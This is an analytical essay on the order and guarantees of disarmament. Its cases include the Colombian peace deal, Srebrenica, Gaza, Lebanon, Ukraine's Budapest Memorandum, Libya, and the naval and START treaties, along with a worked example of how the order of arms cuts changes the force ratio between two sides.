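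Diario Libre's *Más de 500 exguerrilleros firmantes del acuerdo de paz en Colombia* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman's Office blames mainly drug traffickers and rebels who had broken with the agreement for the danger to former guerrillas. Walter's theory would lead one to expect that danger to come from the enemy who signed the treaty. The Colombian state failed to protect people who had given up the means to protect themselves.

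The Colombian state has also been slow to keep its other promises. Infobae's *The Economist lanzó duras críticas a la implementación del Acuerdo de Paz* (2026) cites a finding by the Kroc Institute, which monitors the agreement, that by November 2025 the state had fully carried out 36 per cent of the 578 provisions and had made little or no progress on another 43 per cent. The agreement promised landless farmers three million hectares within 12 years, but at the current pace this would take about 400 years, according to an official estimate in MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026). Abelardo de la Espriella, who became president in August 2026, calls the agreement a "false peace" and has cut the budget of the court it created. At his government's request, the UN mission will no longer monitor land reform. The FARC gave up its weapons within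 months in return for promises that later governments would have to keep for many years.

Some FARC commanders took up arms again. Bohemia's *Colombia, diez años de paz por cumplir* (2026) describes how Iván Márquez, the group's former chief negotiator, did so in August 2019, accusing the state of betrayal. But Diario Libre reports that about 11,000 of the more than 14,100 people who signed the peace agreement are still complying with it. They may still comply because they are tired of war, have families and farms, or see no safer choice.

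### Srebrenica

Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia, was close to falling to Bosnian Serb forces in April 1993 when the UN Security Council declared it a safe area. Two days later, the commanders of the two armies agreed that the Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) defenders would give up their weapons in the town. A Canadian company of UN peacekeepers collected the weapons and within days declared the demilitarisation a success.

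According to the UN Secretary-General's 1999 report on the fall of Srebrenica, about 300 weapons were collected, many of which did not work, along with a few heavy weapons with little ammunition. The defenders had moved many of their light weapons out of town. A second agreement in May extended the demilitarised zone to the surrounding enclave and required the Serbs to withdraw the heavy weapons that threatened it once the Bosniaks had disarmed, but the Serbs did not withdraw them.

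The protection was weak from the start. The UN's planners estimated that deterring attacks on Bosnia's six safe areas would take 34,000 more troops, but the Security Council authorised 7,600. By July 1995, a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers were guarding Srebrenica. When the Serbs attacked, the Bosniaks asked for their surrendered weapons back, but the Dutch refused because defending the enclave was the UN's responsibility. NATO aircraft bombed the attackers only on 11 July, the day the town fell. Over the following days, Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys and drove out the women and young children.

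Returning a few hundred guns in poor condition would probably not have saved the town. Accepting the deal in 1993 was not necessarily a mistake either, because the alternative may have been immediate defeat. But the defenders gave up weapons in return for a promise of protection, and that promise gave other governments a reason to think that someone was already dealing with the danger.

### Leaders, fighters and communities

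An agreement can make a movement's leaders safer while leaving its fighters or supporters in more danger.

| | Leaders | Ordinary fighters | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | Entered government | Most prisoners went free by 2000 | Few political killings, but walls still separate some districts and paramilitary beatings continued |
| Colombia | Got seats in Congress and bodyguards, though some returned to war | 501 killings verified by the UN | Less violence at first, then new armed groups |
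| Srebrenica | The main commander had left before the final attack | Many died trying to escape or after capture | Mass murder and expulsion |

The people who negotiate often face less risk than others on their side. In Colombia, a former commander in Bogotá may have an armed escort, while a former foot soldier farms in a valley that traffickers want to control. When thousands of men tried to walk from Srebrenica to Bosnian government territory, soldiers led the column, and many near the front got through before Serb forces cut off the people behind them.

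In rural Colombia, new armed groups moved into areas that the FARC had left and the state did not fill. As early as 2018, the UN found that most murders of community leaders took place in such areas or where the state was weak, according to Dialogos' *Κολομβία*. Colombia's armed forces estimate that the remaining armed groups grew from about 13,000 members in 2022 to 29,000 in 2026, more than twice the number of FARC fighters who disarmed. Forced displacement rose by 740 per cent between 2017 and 2025. When the FARC left, villagers lost a protector that had also ruled many of them by force.

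### Missing and broken guarantees

Parties know when they lack a guarantee and can act accordingly. Most of the groups in Walter's study that negotiated without one kept fighting until one side won, which prolonged the war. The IRA instead disarmed over several years while it watched what its opponents did. Both options are unattractive to a mediator who wants quick results, but they leave the party some control over how exposed it becomes.

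A broken promise of protection harms a group after it has given up weapons. At Srebrenica the promise failed within days, too fast for the people who relied on it to find another protector. In Colombia it has failed slowly and only in part, so former fighters have had time to move away, ask for bodyguards or, in a minority of cases, rearm. An outsider who can't be sure of keeping such a promise may therefore do less harm by saying so before the group hands in its weapons, even if the group then keeps some of them.

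## Who should move first?

If nobody will protect a party that disarms, the order of the steps determines who takes the risk. The weaker or the stronger side can move first, both can move at once, or they can take turns.

Suppose that the stronger side has 150 weapons, the weaker side has 100, and attacking is again worthwhile for a side with at least twice as many weapons as the other. Each side has agreed to cut its arsenal by a third, and later to cut the remainder by a third. They end up with 67 and 44 weapons whichever side moves first, but the order of the cuts changes the ratio between them along the way.

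| Order | Holdings after each move (stronger side's listed first) | Highest ratio | Who is exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker side makes both its cuts first | 150–67, 150–44, 100–44, 67–44 | 3.4 | The weaker side, from its first cut |
| Stronger side makes both its cuts first | 100–100, 67–100, 67–67, 67–44 | 1.5 | Neither |
| Both cut at once | 100–67, 67–44 | 1.5 | Neither |
| They take turns, stronger side first | 100–100, 100–67, 67–67, 67–44 | 1.5 | Neither |
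| They take turns, weaker side first | 150–67, 100–67, 100–44, 67–44 | 2.25 | The weaker side, after each of its cuts |

The stronger side could give up 99 weapons before its rival moved and still be safe, but the weaker side would become vulnerable after giving up 25. Moving at the same time is safe here only because both sides cut by the same proportion. If each gave up 50 weapons, which sounds just as fair, they would have 100 and 50, and the weaker side would be vulnerable.

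A first move also gives the other side evidence about intentions. The evidence is strong when the weaker side chooses to go first, because a party that planned to fight would hardly begin by exposing itself. The stronger side risks less by going first, so its move proves less, and its rival may suspect that it is only scrapping surplus. The stronger side is more convincing if it gives up something it would need for an attack, such as a forward base.

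When both sides move at once, neither learns how the other would behave with an advantage, and if the timing slips, each can accuse the other of starting late. Taking turns shows whether each party keeps its word after getting what it wanted, but the side that has just moved is at risk until the other replies.

On these numbers the stronger side should go first, but in practice it often demands that the weaker side go first. It may want to keep its leverage. It may also fear harm that a ratio of weapons doesn't measure, because a group with no hope of winning a war can still kill a thousand civilians in a morning.

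### Osgood's plan

Around 1960, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one of the Cold War rivals should move first, under a plan he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. As Bunn and Holloway (1998) describe it in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, one side announces a series of conciliatory steps, carries them out, and invites the other to respond without saying exactly how. It takes several steps even if the other side does not respond at first. For example, a state might remove 50 warheads from its missiles in view of the rival's satellites and say that it plans to remove more.

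Two similar strategies leave the first mover less exposed. In tit-for-tat, a state takes one step and waits for a response before taking another. In what Bunn and Holloway call conditional reciprocity, a state might say it will remove 100 warheads only if its rival does the same or something equivalent.

Osgood wanted the first mover to take limited risks without gambling its survival. According to Heinrich's *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*, he regarded the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons as a secure base for taking such risks. A village that owns only rifles would have to move first without such a base.

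Osgood wanted the steps to include some real military reduction that the rival could easily verify, while the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, the other leading advocate of gradual steps, thought symbolic gestures could be enough at first. Heinrich also cites the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson, who argued that conciliatory steps are more credible when they are costly, irrevocable and leave the initiator more vulnerable. Osgood and Etzioni accepted that steps might be costly but wanted the risks to stay small. A step can be costly but carry little risk, as when a state scraps an expensive new bomber it does not need for its defence.

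Daniel Druckman, whom Heinrich also discusses, doubted that distrustful rivals could find suitable steps. He argued that small steps would get no response and large ones would make the initiator vulnerable. He thought reciprocity was more a result of improving relations than a cause.

### Tests in the laboratory

In the 1970s Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, began testing Osgood's plan with the prisoner's dilemma. His participants played against a simulated opponent that followed a fixed programme.

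*Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) reports the experiment that bears most directly on the order of moves. Its 96 participants, half of them women, chose before the opponent, after it, or at the same time. In the first ten rounds, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the next ten, it either continued to do so or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with some retaliation when participants exploited it. In the last ten, it always cooperated.

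The conciliatory strategy drew more cooperation in all three move orders, even from participants who chose second and could safely exploit the opponent. The difference persisted in the last ten rounds, when the opponent no longer retaliated. Without the strategy, participants who chose second cooperated less than the others, which suggests that moving first is a disadvantage for a party that hasn't explained what it is doing.

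This comparison cannot separate the effect of the announcements from the effect of cooperating more often. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) had used a harder test, in which 32 groups and 32 individuals each faced one of four strategies. Osgood's plan drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, cooperating at random half the time, or a competitive strategy that used announcements to deceive. But the tit-for-tat opponent never communicated, so communication may again explain some of the difference. The advantage also disappeared near the end of the last ten rounds, when all four opponents were cooperating every time without announcing it.

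In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981), 48 participants received one of two handwritten notes from their opponent, or no note. One note promised cooperation if the participant cooperated, and the other promised it unconditionally. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional promise increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and was easiest to exploit.

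Firmness before conciliation may also help. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women could fine an opponent ten points for failing to cooperate, and the opponent could fine them in return. The opponent then began sending honest promises of cooperation. At first, women who had been fined an equal ten points in return responded better to these promises than women who had been fined 5 or 20.

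In all these experiments a programme made the concessions, so they cannot show whether a real party would feel safe enough to go first.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Supporters of Osgood's plan often cite President Kennedy's speech of June 1963, in which he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, responded by announcing an end to the production of strategic bombers. Heinrich points out that Kennedy's offer was conditional, while Osgood's plan calls for unconditional first steps. Etzioni considered the episode a success for gradual steps but described most of the concessions as highly symbolic.

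The withdrawals of autumn 1991 involved thousands of weapons. President George H. W. Bush announced the American measures on television, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later.

| | United States, 27 September 1991 | Soviet Union, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy the same types, and nuclear mines |
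| Short-range weapons at sea | Take them off surface ships and attack submarines, then store or destroy them | Do the same |
| Long-range forces | Take bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles already due for retirement | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert |
| What followed | Withdrawals finished by July 1992, and the last artillery shells were in pieces by 2003 | Short-range weapons in the other republics were back in Russia by May 1992, and Russia later reported large cuts |

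Neither side had a right to inspect what the other had done. Western estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range weapons in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000, so outsiders could not tell what share Russia had destroyed. American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it had promised. The withdrawals at sea were also easy to reverse, because a navy can put stored warheads back on its ships.

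Bush's announcement resembles Osgood's plan in some ways. He made a public commitment before the Soviets had promised anything, and Gorbachev's reply went beyond the American measures in places. But Bush made one large offer rather than a series of gradual ones, and it followed a treaty on long-range weapons that the two governments had signed that July. Bunn and Holloway found that in most cases where unilateral steps led to cooperation, the two sides had talked beforehand.

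Neither country had much of an exposure window, because each kept thousands of long-range warheads. The American weapons in Europe had also lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, dissolved that summer. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August, Washington had reason to fear that Moscow might lose control of its weapons, so it wanted them in central storage whatever Moscow's intentions were. The withdrawals therefore fit Druckman's view at least as well as Osgood's. They show that a secure state can go first quickly and without verification when relations are already improving, but they offer little guidance for a party that would be left defenseless.

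### Gaza

In Gaza, Hamas has weapons to give up, while Israel has land. Israel holds about 65 per cent of the territory, according to Williams and Hodali in *Israel to allow first batch of international peacekeepers into Gaza*. Because the two sides would give up different things, a ratio of weapons cannot show when the exchange is fair.

The current dispute began with a 20-point plan President Trump unveiled on 29 September 2025. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October, and the first phase secured the release of hostages. As JNS explains in *Inside the growing rift between Israel and Trump's Board of Peace*, the second phase was supposed to dismantle Hamas's army and government. Israeli withdrawal would depend on progress towards this, and some Israeli forces would stay until the threat had receded. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan, and Trump set up an international body, the Board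 of Peace, to carry it out.

Hamas at first opposed the Board's roadmap for disarmament but accepted it on 30 July 2026, according to *Board of Peace threatens to withdraw from Gaza unless Netanyahu follows roadmap* (Weiss, 2026). The Board presented the roadmap the next day. *Trump proposes Gaza roadmap* (Eichner, 2026) lists its main parts: Hamas and other militias would disarm, Israel would withdraw in phases, and a Palestinian committee would take over the government under international oversight.

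Hamas would hand over its weapons only after the committee and an international force had entered Gaza, The Times of Israel reports in *Board of Peace hails Gaza 'turning point'*. Each Israeli withdrawal would then follow a step in Hamas's disarmament. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's envoy, told the Security Council on 26 August that withdrawal "follows verified decommissioning and proceeds in phases".

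Hamas said the agreement would go ahead only if Israel met its ceasefire obligations, according to Open Magazine's *Explained*. In practice, this means Hamas would trade steps on weapons for steps by Israel, including on withdrawal. Israel officially rejected the roadmap. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu insists that Hamas surrender all its weapons before Israeli troops leave, and the foreign ministry says no reconstruction will begin until all of Gaza is demilitarised. Kobi Michael, an Israeli researcher, told JNS the roadmap requires compromises Israel never agreed to. Mladenov says he is only asking for what Netanyahu had already approved.

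Israelis fear that Hamas would use a slow process to rearm. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, though far weaker than the Israeli army, led an attack that killed 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. The Times of Israel reports that Hamas has been restoring its rule and refilling its ranks since the ceasefire. On 30 November 2026 one of its leaders, Khalil al-Hayya, said the group remained committed to "the project of jihad".

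Hamas also has reason to be afraid. Israel has kept killing Hamas commanders during the ceasefire, so a fighter who gives up his rifle may expect to be easier to kill. Civilians are at risk whichever side moves first. Williams and Hodali report that tens of thousands of people live in tents and makeshift shelters. The Hamas-run health ministry counts more than 74,000 Palestinians killed since October 2023, including a few thousand since the ceasefire.

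Little happened until late November. Israel's election of 27 October produced no decisive majority, and Netanyahu stayed on as a caretaker. On 22 November Josh Gruenbaum, an adviser to the Board, threatened that the Board would walk away. He also told the Jerusalem Post that Israelis should ask their own government why disarmament had not begun (*Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*). On 29 November Israel's security cabinet voted to let in the first peacekeepers.

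The vote left the peacekeepers' role unsettled. The Israeli foreign ministry says they will disarm Hamas, but The Times of Israel expects them only to accept weapons that Hamas chooses to hand over. The Palestinian committee still had no permission to enter. According to JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026), Mladenov warned on 30 November that neither side "may treat the other's delay as license for its own inaction".

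Politics explains the timing of the Israeli vote better than any agreed sequence does. Hamas had not begun to disarm, so the concession was not a response to any step on weapons. But the election had ended, and the White House had begun to press openly. Netanyahu also depends on ultranationalists who want Israel to annex Gaza, and no order of steps would satisfy them.

Ideology may matter as much on the other side. If Hamas still means to destroy Israel, it can agree to any sequence and wait for a better moment. Al-Hayya's speech is some evidence that it does, though leaders also say such things to hold their followers together. Whether Hamas lets in the committee, the new police and the peacekeepers would be a better test of its intentions. Mladenov suggested another test when he called on Israel to stop its assassinations and see whether Hamas gave up its weapons.

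### Lebanon

Lebanon has tried several sequences within two years. The November 2024 ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, the Shia movement that Iran supports, called for both sides to move at once. According to the Lebanese broadcaster Al Jadeed, Israel was to leave southern Lebanon within 60 days while the Lebanese army deployed south of the Litani river. Two years later Israel still occupied parts of the country and continued to attack it.

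On 5 August 2025 the Lebanese government decided that only the state should hold weapons. The army began in the south and planned to move north later. Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*, an opinion article, says that in January 2026 the army declared the first phase largely complete, although it could not reach some sites. Hezbollah remained an independent military power in the rest of the country.

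On 2 March 2026 the government demanded that Hezbollah stop all its military activity. New ceasefire deals with Israel followed in April and June. The June deal provided for "pilot zones" in which only the Lebanese army could operate.

The Israeli and Lebanese ambassadors signed the 14-point framework agreement in Washington, and it became public on 27 June. It makes Israeli withdrawal depend on the verified disarmament of Hezbollah and other armed groups, according to The Week's *Will the Israel–Lebanon framework agreement hold without Hezbollah at the table?* (2026). *US-backed Israel-Lebanon framework ties IDF pullout to Hezbollah disarmament* (Bihler, 2026) reports that the agreement is also meant to keep reconstruction money away from these groups. In Arab News' *Israel deal is not peace treaty but 'process to end hostilities'* (2026), a senior Lebanese official insisted that its only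 purpose was to end the fighting.

Hezbollah, which took no part in the talks, rejected the agreement immediately. i24NEWS's *Israel, Lebanon sign US-backed framework agreement tying IDF withdrawal to Hezbollah disarmament* (2026) quotes its warning that "without the resistance, nothing will pass". On 11 November its leader, Naim Qassem, urged the government to withdraw from the agreement because Israel had carried out none of it. According to *Sheikh Qassem*, a report by Hezbollah's television station, Al-Manar, he ruled out any disarmament under occupation but was open to talks once Israel had left.

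The army started work in three pilot zones in July and reported seizing weapons. According to a report by the Washington Institute think tank, summarised by the news site Lebanon 24, Israel believes Hezbollah still has military infrastructure in these zones and refuses to withdraw further until someone has checked them. Military talks in Tampa, Florida, on 20 to 22 October ended without agreement on who should do the checking. The United States could not find a third party that both countries would accept. By mid-November, nobody had certified any of the zones.

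Each side can point to a time when the other failed to reciprocate. After Israel left southern Lebanon in May 2000, Hezbollah kept its weapons, arguing that Israel still held a disputed border area, and went on to build a much larger arsenal. Israelis therefore fear that Hezbollah would return to any area their troops leave, perhaps among displaced villagers going home. Hezbollah's supporters can answer that the Lebanese army cleared much of the south in 2025 and Israeli troops stayed anyway. People in the Lebanese border villages face Israeli attacks now and have little reason to believe their army could stop an invasion.

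The Lebanese government also fears fighting its own citizens. The Washington Institute considers this the main obstacle. It blames the government's lack of political will more than the army's weakness or the missing inspectors, and says the government has put avoiding a clash with Hezbollah ahead of carrying out the agreement. That judgement seems too confident while Israel and Lebanon cannot agree on inspectors, because even if the government sent in its troops, it could not prove that they had succeeded.

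The Taif agreement of 1989, which helped end Lebanon's civil war, does not resolve the dispute. It called for all militias to dissolve and hand their weapons to the state, and dealt with Israeli withdrawal in a separate chapter. According to *Accord de Taëf* (Libnanews), it neither exempts Hezbollah by name nor explicitly requires Israel to leave before militias disarm. The dispute has since moved to the United Nations. *Hezbollah rejects internationalizing the 'framework agreement' between Lebanon and Israel* (Arab News, 2026) reported on 29 November that Hezbollah and its ally Amal were trying to keep the framework out of a Security Council resolution, which they fear could bring in foreign troops.

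Changing who moves first would probably not be enough to disarm Hezbollah. Qassem has offered talks after an Israeli withdrawal, but he has not offered to give up weapons. In the same speech he defended cooperation with armed groups in Palestine, Yemen and Iraq, so Hezbollah's arsenal serves a regional alliance as well as the villages of southern Lebanon. Even a complete Israeli withdrawal would remove only one of its reasons to stay armed.

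Order could still matter in a single zone. The Washington Institute proposed that independent technical teams inspect each pilot zone and certify that it is clear, and that the Israeli step to follow be fixed in advance. Neither side would then have to risk everything on the other's response, and a promise broken in one zone would warn the other side about the next. Hezbollah would still have to let the inspectors in, or the army would have to force it to.

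## What happened to states that gave up or limited major weapons?

People who think disarmament is dangerous often cite Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil, and Libya, which gave up a programme to build them. Foreign forces later attacked both. The Washington Times (2026) quotes analysts at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, as saying that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. Ukraine and Libya disarmed while their potential enemies kept their weapons. Other states have limited weapons jointly with a rival, and have worried mainly about what happens when the limits end.

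### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs and a seventh under construction when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He had them taken apart in secret. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. De Klerk revealed the bombs to parliament only in March 1993.

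Nobody promised South Africa protection in return for giving up its nuclear weapons. De Klerk told parliament that the bombs had become superfluous and were harming the country's foreign relations. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola, Namibia was becoming independent, and the Cold War was ending. In his account, the danger receded before the weapons went, so the country spent hardly any time disarmed and still under threat. Some observers suspect that the white government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. South Africa stored the highly enriched uranium from the bombs under international inspection, which gave it a hedge.

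No foreign army has invaded since. This is weak evidence that disarmament is safe, because none seemed likely to invade in 1991.

### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory. The short-range warheads had gone to Russia by May 1992, after Bush and Gorbachev announced withdrawals.

Experts still disagree about whether Kyiv could have used the long-range weapons. Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired the missiles immediately. But Ukrainian officers guarded them, and Ukrainian factories had built many of the missiles and their guidance systems, so engineers might eventually have bypassed the locks. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) describes Ukraine as having much of the necessary expertise but not a complete weapons industry. It could not make new warheads, and trying to keep the old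 ones would have risked isolation when its economy was collapsing. Ukraine gave up a possible deterrent, and how much security it lost depends on how likely it was to have made that deterrent work.

Ukraine's parliament was openly worried about disarming. In November 1993 it approved the START treaty on long-range weapons, but declared that Ukraine was bound to eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads, and demanded security guarantees. Two months later the Ukrainian, Russian and American presidents agreed that, within ten months, Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. Either side could have stopped delivering if the other did. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

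Protection for Ukraine was harder to arrange than fuel, which could be delivered in instalments. The Budapest Memorandum, formally the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession* (1994), has six points.

| Point | Wording | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "to respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine" | No penalty for breaking the promise |
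| 2 | "to refrain from the threat or use of force" | Allows self-defence and other uses of force under the UN Charter |
| 3 | "to refrain from economic coercion" | Covers only coercion meant to gain advantage from Ukraine's sovereign rights |
| 4 | "to seek immediate United Nations Security Council action" | Applies only to aggression, or a threat of it, in which nuclear weapons are used |
| 5 | "not to use nuclear weapons" | Lapses if Ukraine attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state |
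| 6 | "will consult" | Sets no deadline and requires no result |

Russia can also veto any Security Council action under point 4. The English title refers to "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that mean "guarantees". All three versions are equally valid, but none obliges anyone to defend Ukraine. Grant notes in a legal analysis that France did not sign the memorandum but issued its own statement the same day.

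When the Ukrainian parliament approved joining the NPT in November 1994, it tried to keep the option of withdrawing. It declared that it would treat a nuclear power's use of force against Ukraine as an exceptional circumstance threatening the country's supreme interests. The NPT uses similar language to describe when a state may withdraw.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, claimed in 2016 that Russia's only obligation under the memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The memorandum's first three points show that this is wrong. Days before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky told a conference in Munich that Ukraine had given up its nuclear weapons and had no security either.

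In a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in late 2024, nearly three quarters of Ukrainians favoured restoring the country's nuclear weapons. Support fell to about half when respondents had to assume that Western countries would impose sanctions and stop their aid. The poll was taken after the invasion, so it can't show how safe Ukrainians felt in the 1990s.

### Libya

After months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It had bought centrifuges for enriching uranium from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but many were still in crates and Libya was years away from a bomb.

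Libya's main reward was the end of its isolation. The United States lifted most sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. That year Britain promised to seek Security Council action if anyone attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons. Like point 4 of the Budapest Memorandum, this promise covered only an unlikely kind of attack. After the decision to give up the weapons programs, Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, told Libyans that nuclear weapons endangered a country instead of protecting it. By 2009 he was complaining that Libya had not received what it was promised.

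In February 2011, Libyans rose against Gaddafi. His forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, and on 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. Western aircraft, later under NATO command, bombed his army until rebels captured and killed him in October. Libya's disarmament was not the reason for the attack, though it may have made attacking less risky. The chemical weapons Libya still had when the uprising began, including about half of its mustard agent, did not deter anyone.

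On 22 March 2011, days after Western air strikes on Libya began, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that the West had used phrases such as "guarantee of security" to coax Libya into disarming and had then "swallowed it up by force". North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Libya's fate cannot explain why it built them. But it gave North Korea a better argument for keeping them, and perhaps made it more afraid to give them up.

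### The naval limits of 1922

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries limited their battleships and other large warships. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares how states could leave this treaty and several later ones, including the two main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

| | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
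|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings | 525,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total on each side |
| Phases | Scrapping first, then almost no new battleships for ten years | Three, ending 3, 5 and 7 years after the treaty took effect | One deadline after 7 years |
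| Inspections | None | 28 short-notice inspections a year | 18 a year |
| Exit | Two years' notice without giving a reason, but not before the end of 1936 | Six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | Three months' notice on the same grounds |

Japan objected to its ceiling over the same kind of ratio as in the worked example with 100 weapons. Sadao Asada explains in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) that Japanese planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defender. With 70 per cent of American tonnage, Japan would face a fleet 1.43 times the size of its own and could expect to defend itself. The treaty gave it only 60 per cent, which raised the ratio to 1.67.

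Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. An American fleet attacking Japan would then have to fight thousands of miles from a well-equipped port. Japan also bargained at a disadvantage, because American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for 60 per cent.

Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the 60 per cent ratio, which was below their own safety margin. But it was probably better than Japan could have won in an arms race, since American industry could outbuild Japan's by a wide margin. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which ended two years later. By then, Finke writes, several parties had broken it in spirit or outright.

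### START and New START

START cut each side's long-range arsenal from a little over 10,000 warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, to 6,000 over seven years, with interim ceilings of 9,150 after three years and 7,950 after five. If one side had cut to 6,000 while the other stayed at 7,950, the larger arsenal would have been only about 1.3 times the size of the smaller. Each side would still have had many warheads on submarines that the other could not reliably find. Neither needed an outside protector because each could still destroy the other after being attacked.

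New START, which took effect in February 2011, cut much less. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States began with 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed launchers and Russia with 1,537 on 521. The United States had to remove 250 warheads and 182 launchers, while Russia was already below both ceilings. This gave American critics some reason to call the treaty one-sided, but the United States gained a limit on how far Russia could build up again and the right to verify its compliance.

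The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes monitoring under New START as less costly and complex than under START. New START had 18 inspections a year, ten fewer than START, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* presents this difference as less worrying because each inspection covered more and Russia had fewer sites. Ten of the 18 inspections were for sites with deployed weapons, according to the State Department. The two sides also exchanged data every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

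Inspections and data exchanges under New START stopped before the treaty ended. Both sides agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. On 28 February 2023, a year into the invasion of Ukraine, Russia gave formal notice that it was suspending inspections and data exchanges. Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Russia's conditions for returning were an end to American support for Ukraine and talks that included France and Britain. The treaty had no provision for such a suspension, and the State Department (2025) called Russia's move legally invalid.

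Russia said it would keep to the ceilings anyway, and apparently mostly did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites US assessments that Russia made no large-scale move above the limits but may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The United States based these assessments on satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors. This suggests that a limit can hold for a time after inspections stop, although Russia also had little to gain from a few dozen extra warheads.

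### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's ceilings for another year if Washington did the same. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

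Each government said it was at a disadvantage. Thomas DiNanno, a US under-secretary of state, called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which New START never covered, an "intolerable disadvantage". He also wanted to limit China's growing arsenal. China replied that the United States and Russia should cut first. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at around 4,000 each. On those numbers, the United States and Russia could make deep cuts before China made any, though they would be less willing to while China is still adding warheads.

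Either side could quickly exceed the arms limits. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 stored weapons available for its bombers and could load them within days or weeks. Adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, and expanding its land-based missile force would take years. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds of weapons to its bombers. If both countries did everything possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation considers this very unlikely.

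Doubling would not let one side disarm the other in a single attack, because submarines at sea would survive. The more immediate danger is that each side now knows less about the other and will plan for the worst. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load warheads if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began expanding.

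Little had changed by late November. On 1 October Putin said again that Russia was ready for talks, but on 20 October his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no two-way dialogue with Washington, according to Vedomosti. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Trump said giving up nuclear weapons was "not an easy thing to do".

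### Leaving the mine ban

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has more than 160 members, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. It gave up a means of defence that Russia, its most dangerous neighbour, kept, much as communities in Jonglei gave up their guns while their Murle neighbours kept theirs.

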